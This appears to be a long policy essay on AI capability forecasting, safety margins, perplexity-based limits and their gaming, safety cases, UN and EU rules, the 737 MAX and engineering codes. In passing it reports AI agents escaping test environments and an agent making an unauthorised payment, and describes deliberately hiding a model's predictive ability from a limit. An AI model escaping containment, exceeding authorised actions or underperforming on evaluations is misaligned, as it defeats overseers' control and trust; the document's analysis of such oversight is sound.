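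Nobody outside Anthropic can fully explain the jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's statement that the jump came from human research, the details of which the company considers too sensitive to publish. The paper adds that more training computation probably contributed. *Claude Mythos #3* argues that the model fits the trend once its larger size is taken into account. If so, Anthropic could have made a better forecast than outsiders, because it knew the model's size. The standard for developers should therefore be to forecast from their own training plans as well as from public trends.

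Epoch AI also found scores for an earlier internal version of Mythos Preview, which scored close to GPT-5.5. A developer that had tested only that version would have seriously underestimated the one customers received.

Claude Fable 5.2 is a more general case. Epoch AI reported in its newsletter of 11 November 2026 that the model had scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, above the earlier trend and five points above the previous record. A year before, the leading score was 154, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a forecaster would have expected about 168. Fable 5.2 beat that by six points, or about five months of progress. This estimate is rough because each score has an error of several points and Epoch AI can revise old scores as new results arrive. About a week later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2. The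 trend has probably become steeper, since two companies beat it in the same month.

Designers also can't tell from a high score on the general index which safeguards to strengthen, because Fable 5.2 could have gained its points in mathematics, programming or biology.

### Thresholds and safety margins

Since forecasts miss by months, a standard could require developers to decide in advance what they will do at each level of ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers name abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. One such ability is helping people with only basic technical training to make and use biological or chemical weapons. To test for it, assessors can ask novices to simulate the work, some with the model and some without.

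Such tests are often imprecise. Suppose 5 of 50 novices succeed without the model and 12 of 50 succeed with it. The model appears to raise the success rate by 14 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 28.5. If the threshold is a 20-point rise, this result doesn't rule out that the model has reached it.

The developer therefore has to act before the measured ability reaches the threshold. The calculation resembles the drone's stopping distance, with progress in place of speed:

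margin = monthly progress × (months between tests + months to prepare safeguards) + largest likely jump + test error

Suppose a company considers a score of 180 on some index dangerous. Scores rise by 14 points a year, the company tests every three months, and it needs two months to prepare safeguards. Over those five months, scores would rise by 5.8 points. A jump like Mythos Preview's, which was seven months ahead of trend, would add 8.2. Test error might add another 5, since Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-5.2 a score of 152 with a range from 149 to 157. These add up to a margin of 19 points, so the company should start preparing safeguards at 161.

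At 14 points a year, that is 16 months before the trend reaches 180. This is a heavy burden on developers and probably explains why they prefer thinner margins. Monthly tests would reduce the margin by only 2.3 points. The company would gain more by testing partly trained versions of each model, because capability that jumps between two finished models may rise steadily during training. Testers would have to give each version the tools and extra training that the finished product will have. Otherwise they will get a falsely reassuring result, like the one from the early version of Mythos Preview.

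The tests must also be hard enough to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives METR's estimate for Mythos Preview as "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. A developer with a 40-hour threshold could not have used those tests to tell whether the model had crossed it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, warned in 2025 that capability tests were not on track to fill the role that safety commitments gave them.

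When a model crosses a threshold, the developer can restrict its release. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which had time to repair their software before attackers had a similar model. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. But restricting release doesn't protect anyone from a model that escapes the developer's control during testing, as some of OpenAI's agents did in 2026. Some thresholds therefore have to apply during training.

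### What frameworks and the EU code require

The large developers publish their own frameworks. Anthropic's first, in 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective computation (which also counts better algorithms) and every three months to catch other improvements. Anthropic aimed for the tests to give warning early enough to leave a sixfold buffer. If a model just passed, its effective computation could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still leave a 1.5-fold buffer. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework also left a buffer by setting alert levels below its critical levels.

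OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards before release for models with "high" capability, and during development as well for models with "critical" capability. The company may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its earlier promise to pause training whenever its safeguards fell behind, partly because competitors had not made the same promise. A company can change its own framework whenever the thresholds become inconvenient, which is the main argument for putting the thresholds in a standard or a law.

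The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is stricter about procedure. Companies that sign it must define measurable tiers of risk based on a model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must estimate when they will reach the next tier and describe the safeguards they would then need. They run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as a date or an amount of training computation, and fuller ones before release. They must also keep a safety margin that allows for later improvements, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that people bypass. If the risk is unacceptable, they must take further measures, such as restricting or withdrawing the model.

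Signing the code is voluntary, though it gives companies a recognised way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code gives no figure for the safety margin and lets each company set its own tiers. A technical standard could supply that figure by requiring companies to publish each forecast before training and its error afterwards. A company whose forecasts had recently missed by seven months would then need a margin of at least seven months.

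### A common limit based on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all leading AI companies share limits on how capable superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. They made the proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a company should have to show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman don't set the first limit or say who would enforce it.

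Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, meaning a word or part of a word. Testers then give it n tokens of text that it has not seen and record the probability p that it assigned to each correct one:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

If the model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, its log-perplexity, which is the same as its pretraining loss, is 0.77. Its perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.15, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of an even choice among 2.15 options. Lower values are better for both measures.

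A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had made the case for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argues that most methods in modern AI draw on the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91 on OpenAI's test, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 and adds that "we may not be testing for them today" (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). This is the best argument for the measure, because a sharp fall in perplexity is a reason to look for abilities that nobody has listed, while a test of hacking can reveal only hacking.

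Perplexity is a poor measure of how far AI exceeds people. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even small language models, which were far less capable than people at almost everything else. Any limit set relative to people would need a different measure.

### What the measure misses

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches them to write code, solve problems and act as assistants. He also warned that a limit based on loss would push companies to rely more on that stage.

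The first objection is easy to check against past models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, while their capability scores were 127 and 149. A Chinese commentary on Kaplan's figures, 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives two more models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
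| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. The Don't Worry About the Vase post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all the progress between those two models.

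Pachocki acknowledges the problem and proposes limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so Kaplan's objection works only against a limit that uses perplexity alone. A better rule would also set a limit on capability once all training is complete and apply whichever limit the model reached first.

### Whether companies could game it

Companies can change the score, which is the average loss per token, without changing the model's ability. Suppose a model assigns the correct word a probability of e^(−2.4), which is a loss of 2.4. If its vocabulary splits the word into two tokens, the average loss is 1.2 per token, and with three tokens it is 0.8. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes them look closer to any fixed limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes most of this difference.

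Deliberate cheating is harder to deal with. A company under a limit wants its model to look worse at prediction than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a capable model that never produces the letter Z, and so has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one. A milder version also works. Suppose a model has a true log-perplexity of 0.70, and its developer trains it to give a probability of one in ten billion to 1% of the correct tokens. Each of those contributes 23 to the total, so the average becomes:

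0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 23 = 0.92

A model at the edge of Pachocki's range for new transformative abilities would then look slightly worse than GPT-4. An auditor could catch this by examining the score token by token, or by briefly retraining the model to see whether its predictions recover. Larsen and colleagues also propose that auditors read the training code and data. They concede that some cases would be unclear, for example if a company changed its training objective for a legitimate reason and the score got worse. Companies can easily game perplexity if they report it themselves, but gaming it is much harder if independent auditors have full access.

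A limit on finished models also lets companies keep discovering better training methods without using them. They could then advance very quickly if someone relaxed the limit or stole the methods. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to restrict this research too, but they still support the perplexity limit, even in its simple form, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance.

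## Proving compliance and controlling changes after release

A perplexity limit, a drone's wind limit or a software agent's spending cap works only if an independent assessor can check it. The assessor has to judge whether the designers stated the system's operating envelope accurately and whether harm will stay small beyond it. Designers increasingly give assessors a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

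### The parts of a safety case

Part of the safety case for the bridge-inspection drone might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Inside version 3 of the envelope, the drone hits a person less than once per 10,000 flight hours |
| Argument | The route planner heads for people at most once per 100 hours, and the monitor and brakes stop the drone in time in at least 99 of 100 such cases |
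| Evidence | Flight logs, 300 staged approaches without a failure, and a worst-case stopping distance of 21.2 m |
| Assumptions | Crews keep people 30 m away, and the staged approaches resemble real ones |

An assessor can challenge each part separately. The claim may be too narrow because it omits traffic crashes caused by a drone falling onto a road. The argument may have a gap, the evidence may be wrong, or crews may let people wander inside the cordon.

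Now suppose the designers staged all 300 approaches 80 m above an open airfield, where a failure couldn't hurt anyone. The drone's envelope ends at 60 m. Under open sky, satellite positioning was accurate to 2 m, but beside a bridge the steel blocks and reflects the signals, and the error can reach 12 m. With the same speed, delay and tailwind as before, the worst-case stopping distance becomes:

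8 × 0.8 + 8² / (2 × 2.5) + 12 = 31.2 m

The drone can therefore reach people who are standing where they should be. The designers reported every test honestly, but the argument fails because the evidence comes from a place where the drone is never deployed.

Evidence from outside the envelope can have some value. The brakes probably work much the same at 80 m as at 20 m, but the designers need a separate argument for that, and no such argument will justify using the positioning figure. An assessor can find many of these gaps by listing each test's recorded conditions next to the envelope's limits.

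### What UL 4600 adds

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, is mainly meant to keep people who write safety cases from overlooking hazards. The American standards organisation UL first published it in 2020. It gives long lists of topics that the safety case has to deal with, from sensor faults to maintenance and the behaviour of passers-by. Designers who leave out a topic generally have to justify the omission, and an independent assessor then checks the safety case. The standard sets no maximum failure rate and requires no road test.

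UL 4600 also ties the safety case to what happens after release by having designers attach safety performance indicators, each with a threshold, to the case's claims. For the drone, one indicator could be how often the planner steers the drone toward people. Suppose the safety case assumes this happens once per 100 flight hours, or four times in 400 hours, but the fleet records 12 in that time. If the assumed rate were still correct, the chance of 12 or more would be less than one in 1,000. Nobody has been hurt, but the assumption is almost certainly false, and the expected rate of hitting someone has risen from one in 10,000 hours to about one in 3,300.

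The lists can't make an argument good. A team could write something under every heading and still rely on tests from an airfield.

### The UN driving regulations

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two regulations on automated driving. Regulation No. 185, due to take effect in January 2027, is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which the US and other countries may write into their own law. A country that decides it can't must explain why in writing, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

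Proving compliance and controlling changes after release rely on the same documents. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's guide to the draft, calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity". The manufacturer must describe the car's operational design domain (ODD), including its limits on roads, weather, light and traffic. It must also run a safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and controlling hazards, and have it audited from development until after release. The safety case must then show that the car is free from unreasonable risk. After release, the manufacturer must monitor its cars, report safety-relevant occurrences to the authorities and use what it learns to correct its list of hazards.

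The requirements for driving itself are general. A car's driving must not cause a collision, and the car must aim to reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the car must also perform at least as well as a competent human driver, but no figure defines that level of performance.

Coverage works the same way. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by Foretellix, which sells testing software, quotes the relevant clauses of Regulation No. 185. The safety case must explain how the chosen scenarios give "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", and state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" behind that judgement. Assessors consider simulation, track tests and road tests together. But the manufacturer proposes the metric, and that choice can greatly change the score. The drone's 25 pairwise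 flights, for example, would score 100% on pairs of conditions and 20% on combinations of three.

The reporting rules also need work. Under draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, a manufacturer should report a performance problem inside the declared ODD if it poses an unreasonable risk or goes beyond expected variation. Two companies could easily interpret those criteria differently. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed measurable criteria, along with indicators that warn of danger before anyone is hurt, such as the distance to the car in front. In American data with 1,402 crashes, that distance distinguished crashes from normal driving fairly well. Given one of each, ranking them by distance would rate the crash as riskier 88% of the time. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the UK found requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching instructions for assessors.

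The motoring federation FIA seems right to call the UN rules the start of an evolving framework and to warn against treating them as proof that the technology works (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026). China has gone further and written a mandatory national standard, which GlobalAutoRegs says will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. China told the UN group that its national rules build on the UN draft with more detailed provisions.

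### Fixed tests or a safety case

US vehicle law has traditionally taken the opposite approach. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which by law must be specific and objective. A similar rule for the drone might require it to stop at least 5 m short of a dummy from 8 m/s in all ten test runs.

Under a rule like that, two laboratories will get the same answer, a small company knows exactly what it has to achieve, and nobody can pass just by writing a good report. But a fixed test covers only what the people who wrote it thought of, and companies can design for the test. Volkswagen did so with diesel cars that detected an emissions test and ran more cleanly during it. The US Environmental Protection Agency said in 2015 that these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. A learned system can end up fitted to the test without any intent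 to cheat, if the published test scenarios get into its training data.

Supporters of safety cases reply that no list of tests could cover everything a driverless car may meet, and that its designers know best where it is weak. A safety case also doesn't need rewriting whenever the technology changes. But the designers also want their car approved. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the team that prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. The team had left more than 40% of the hazards open, and the independent adviser had not checked the work properly.

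*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) separates requirements that allow a pass or fail in each test from "soft" ones without strict metrics, for which a manufacturer has to supply evidence and a convincing argument. Stopping distance can be tested, for example, but the manufacturer has to argue that its designers have found the important hazards. A regulator can ask for both tests and arguments. It could also draw some test conditions at random from the declared envelope after the designers have frozen the software, which would keep the tests objective and make it much harder to tailor the software to them.

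HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), from a British vehicle-testing company, proposes one approval for a vehicle and another for its deployment in a particular environment. If drones were approved this way, the council with the windy gorge would have to show that its bridge lies inside the drone's envelope, so the drone's maker wouldn't have to foresee every bridge.

### What the EU AI Act requires

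The EU's AI Act makes parts of both duties law for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and for AI used as a safety component in certain products. It applies to anyone who places such a system on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Suppose a company sells a model that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. Under Article 3 of the EU AI Act, the model's intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use that the company gives in its instructions, technical documents and advertising, so the company can't advertise the model for nursing jobs and then exclude them in the manual. Article 9 requires the company to assess the risks of the intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a busy manager rejecting everyone below a certain score without reading the applications.

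Article 13 comes closest to requiring a stated envelope. The instructions must give the system's accuracy and the known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, which means they can understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and stop it safely. Article 15 requires resilience against errors and faults, and the Act mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve it.

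A system's classification depends largely on the purpose its provider declares, which is the weak point of these rules. A company that sells a general assistant and sincerely rules out its use in recruitment may avoid the high-risk duties, even if it knows that some employers use the assistant to rank applicants. Article 25 then shifts the duties to an employer who changes the purpose in this way. That is reasonable for a large employer with engineers, but a small shop can't test a language model the way its provider can.

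None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026:

| Systems | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

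Missing standards were one reason for the delay. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and technical standards are meant to set out how to demonstrate it. A company that follows an officially published standard is presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have published one standard, on quality management, and are still developing the rest. The Commission hasn't yet requested any for general-purpose models.

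Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they only gave Brussels more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but someone who thinks it demands too little could object to the delay just as strongly. Either way, a company designing a recruitment model today knows which subjects it must cover, but not what result would be good enough.

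The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. A company that takes 67 days to notice an unauthorised payment, as OpenAI did with one of its agents, would therefore have until day 82 to report it. A reporting deadline should come with a duty to look for incidents.

### Aviation and the 2026 agent incidents

Aircraft mostly fall outside the Act's direct requirements, but the EU applies similar ones through its aviation rules. The first step is EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published for comment in November 2025, which would turn much of EASA's machine learning guidance into detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, with accepted ways to meet them. An applicant could propose another method but would have to convince EASA that it was as good. The proposal covers systems that assist people or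 work in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later. The bridge drone, which flies itself while a pilot watches, might belong to either group.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The first big case under these powers may be the escapes of AI agents from test environments. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

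Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't reach these cases because it exempts research and testing before a product's release, but the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether a test counts as real-world when its designers meant to keep it inside a laboratory but the agent got out. If it doesn't, developers would face lighter duties before release, when they know least about what their models can do. Legislators should close that gap whatever the investigations find.

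### When a change needs fresh approval

A safety case describes one version of a system in one envelope. Designers will want to change both, and repeating the whole approval each time would discourage even safety repairs. They need a rule for which changes matter:

| Change to the drone | What it affects | Fresh approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Another bridge inside the envelope | Nothing, if the conditions there really are within the limits | No |
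| A country with different flight rules | Claims about following the rules | Yes, for those claims |
| Speed limit raised from 8 to 12 m/s | Every claim that depends on speed | Yes |
| Image model retrained | All evidence about the old model | Yes, unless an approved plan covers it |

UN negotiators have discussed a similar rule for cars. GlobalAutoRegs describes a proposal under which adding an area within the existing operational design domain (ODD) might not require changing the ODD, but adding one with different traffic laws would require an amended safety case.

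The seemingly modest change in speed nearly doubles the worst-case stopping distance, from 21.2 m to 40.4 m, which is well beyond the cordon. To catch such effects, designers can record which limits each claim depends on. When a limit changes, they reopen every claim that depends on it.

A new version of a system may be unsafe even if its operating envelope hasn't changed, because a more capable model may get around the old limits. Many companies rent their models from a supplier who can update them at any time. Their contracts should let them stay on the version they assessed until they have tested the next one.

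The FDA, the US medical regulator, can approve some changes to medical devices in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. Changes outside the plan generally fall under the ordinary rules, which may require a new submission.

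One of the FDA's examples is software that monitors intensive-care patients for signs of instability. A plan could allow retraining that reduces false alarms without increasing missed cases. If the retrained software could also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the manufacturer couldn't simply start advertising that ability, because doctors would use the software differently.

The drone's designers could write a plan for retraining the image model. It might allow new photographs from similar bridges, require fresh tests in every band of light, and keep the old model ready in case the new one does badly.

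The first is the standard of comparison. Suppose the approved model misses 0.5% of cables, the safety case tolerates 1%, and the plan lets each update be up to 5% worse than the one before, to allow for test error. After 15 updates the miss rate could be:

0.5% × 1.05¹⁵ = 1.04%

A drone may no longer meet its safety case even if every update passed its checks, so the plan should compare each new model with the one the regulator approved.

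Reusing the tests also makes it more likely that a bad model will pass. If each bad model has a 5% chance of passing by luck and the results are independent, a team that tries five has a 23% chance that at least one passes. The plan should limit the number of attempts and require new test data for the final one.

The AI Act similarly allows for planned changes to a system that keeps learning after release. If the provider planned and documented the changes at the first assessment, they don't count as substantial modifications and don't require another assessment. But the Act generally covers high-risk systems that were on the market before its deadlines only if their designs later change significantly, so a company may avoid new duties by not improving an old system.

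### The Boeing 737 MAX

A well-documented recent failure of change control involved conventional software on the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added a function called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

MCAS originally worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres that combined a high g-force with a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and dropped the g-force condition, because there is no high g-force to detect at those speeds. The stabiliser also has less effect at low speeds, so Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move it from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees (US House Transportation Committee, final report, 2020). After these changes,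 MCAS could act in ordinary flight, and one faulty angle sensor could set it off. It could also act again five seconds after the pilots corrected it.

The safety assessment had assumed 0.6 degrees, so the change should have reopened it. The US Transportation Department's inspector general (2020) found that Boeing didn't submit certification documents to the FAA detailing the change. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers said they didn't.

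The assessment also relied on pilots as the fallback, and Boeing assumed they would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. The NTSB (2019) found that Boeing's simulator tests had included the unwanted stabiliser movement but not the failed sensor behind it, which would also set off several other warnings. The House committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic.

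On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019 after a similar failure. The two accidents killed 346 people.

The FAA required a redesign before the aircraft returned to service in the US in late 2020. MCAS now compares both angle sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and can't overpower a pilot pulling back on the controls. All three changes limit what MCAS can do when it is wrong. Boeing could have made them in 2016 if somebody had traced the new limit back to the old assumptions.

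### Who should assess

The 737 MAX also shows the risk of letting a company assess itself. The FAA lets some Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf, because they know the aircraft and the FAA has too few engineers. The inspector general found that the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans by November 2016. In a 2016 Boeing survey published by the House committee, 39% of these employees who responded perceived potential undue pressure. An international review panel (2019) concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently.

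Self-assessment is still the cheapest method, and the people doing it are often the best informed. The AI Act relies on it for most of its listed high-risk uses, including recruitment. That might be tolerable if an authority regularly checked a random sample of the files, but it seems too weak for systems that can kill people.

An outside certifier paid by the company usually depends on it for the next contract, so it is less independent than it looks. The best evidence comes from pollution control in Gujarat, in western India, where factories used to choose and pay their own environmental auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that these auditors reported 7% of plants above the legal limit for particulates, when the real figure was 59%. The researchers then randomly assigned auditors to some of the plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had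 a second team recheck part of their work. The auditors became 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution.

Assessing an AI safety case takes more judgement than measuring smokestack emissions, so rechecking one would cost more and be less conclusive. But the same payment arrangement could easily be used for AI, with companies paying into a common fund and a public body choosing the assessor.

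A public authority does not depend on the company for business, and it can compel the company to hand over records. But it struggles to match the company's expertise, because AI companies pay far more than regulators and know their own systems better. It may also face political pressure to approve a national champion's system. Under the UN system, countries generally recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and a manufacturer can choose where to apply, which rewards authorities that are quick and lenient.

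Compliance is harder to assess when one company supplies a system and another builds it into a product. The UK has raised the possibility of approving an automated driving system separately from the car, so that several manufacturers could use it without repeating the assessment. GlobalAutoRegs lists drawbacks the UK identified, including suppliers who withhold information and unclear legal responsibility. A hospital that buys a language model faces the same problems, usually with less bargaining power than a car manufacturer.

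For a system like the drone, a sensible division of work would be for the designers to write the safety case, an assessor chosen by someone else to look for flaws in it, and a public authority to decide whether to approve the system. The authority needs enough engineers of its own to recognise a bad assessment, and the right to reopen the approval when reports from the system's use contradict the safety case.

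## Professional codes, licences and liability for designers

A regulator can approve or ban the bridge-inspection drone without knowing who designed it. If its monitor proves too slow, the company may lose the approval and pay a fine, but the engineer who chose the setting may face no consequences. Professional codes, licences and liability law can make that engineer personally answerable.

Engineers often know about a danger before any assessor does. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) recounts that software engineers at Volkswagen objected to their managers about the emissions-cheating software but did not take their objections to the authorities.

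### What the codes require

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2018) publishes a code for everyone who works in computing. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) adopted nearly the same text in January 2019, replacing "computing professionals" with "AI professionals". IEEE has a much shorter code. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) writes its code for licensed engineers in the US.

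| Subject | ACM and AAAI | IEEE | NSPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Tell the employer or client about any missing expertise | Take on work only if qualified, or after disclosing limitations | Take on work only if qualified, and sign nothing outside one's competence |
| Evaluating risk | Evaluate systems thoroughly, with extraordinary care for machine learning | Make honest and realistic claims from the available data | Approve only documents that meet applicable standards |
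| Disclosing limits | Disclose all relevant capabilities, limitations and potential problems | Promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public | Leave out no material fact |
| Unsafe systems | Reassess unpredictable risks often, or don't deploy | No specific rule | Refuse to sign substandard plans, and withdraw if the client insists |
| Written envelope or fallback | Not required | Not required | Only if an applicable standard requires it |

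The ACM rule on disclosure comes closest to requiring an operating envelope. But the drone's designers could comply by telling a customer that the image model "may struggle in difficult light", which doesn't state a limit that anyone could check. ACM also wants leaders to teach their staff that nobody is likely to anticipate every operating condition and that software errors are inevitable, but its code does not require anyone to design a fallback for those errors.

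If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, ACM's code requires its developers to reassess them frequently or not deploy it. This rule should cover every general-purpose model. The code doesn't define "frequently", so a company that reviewed its public assistant once a year could claim to comply.

AAAI made few changes to the ACM text, and one of them weakens it. Under the ACM code, people should use personal information only for legitimate ends and without violating anyone's rights. AAAI replaced this with a rule to follow applicable laws and regulations, which protects people less where privacy law is weak.

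NSPE's rule on standards is probably the most useful for the two duties, because it becomes stricter whenever the standards do. If a drone standard required a written envelope and a tested fallback, a licensed engineer who approved a design without them would breach the NSPE code, even if the code's wording hadn't changed. The code also requires an engineer whose judgement is overruled in a way that endangers life to notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority.

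AAAI can suspend or expel members, and ACM can take "remedial action", but neither can stop anyone from working. State licensing boards, which have their own rules of conduct for engineers, can take away a licence.

Companies also publish codes for their models, which are easy to confuse with codes for people. In September 2026 Microsoft AI opened a consultation on a draft "Humanist AI Code of Conduct". *Microsoft AI opens review on Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (Daws, 2026) describes the draft as a set of constraints on training and deploying models. Microsoft can rewrite its code, as OpenAI can rewrite its Model Spec. If a model breaks its company's code, the company may retrain it, but an engineer has not necessarily done anything wrong. An engineer who lied about how often the model broke the code would breach the ACM code, which would still apply in their next job.

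### Whether codes change what people do

ACM intends its code to help people make ethical decisions. McNamara and colleagues tested this with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the US. Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. The researchers told a randomly chosen half that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the other half that the backbone was the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

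All participants then considered 11 dilemmas, most based on questions that programmers had posted online. For each, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the answers, for either students or professionals.

One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen case. These are the participants who said they would write software to evade a test:

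| | Shown the code | Not shown the code |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) |
| Professionals | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |

The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. For the professionals, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 13 percentage points to a rise of 24. Even so, two in five experienced developers said they would write such software, which is alarming.

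Knowing about the scandal seemed to matter more than the professional code. None of the 19 students who mentioned it would have written the software, but 12 of the other 44 would have. The researchers did not assign this knowledge at random, so students who follow such news may already have been more cautious. The result still suggests that professional bodies should teach from real failures, such as the Tempe crash and the Boeing 737 MAX, as well as from lists of principles.

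The experiment tested the effect of reading a code once, in an imaginary job with no penalty for ignoring it. The control group had also heard that the company valued ethics, which could have reduced the difference between the groups. Several earlier studies in other fields found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, but others found no effect. The experiment is fairly good evidence that handing developers a code achieves little, but much weaker evidence about a code whose breach could end someone's career.

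### Sharma's case for licences

*AI's Hippocratic Oath*, a 2025 law article by Sharma, proposes requiring engineers to hold a licence to build commercial AI products. To get one, they would need approved training and proof of competence, and to keep it they would have to follow binding technical and ethical standards. A board could suspend or revoke the licence.

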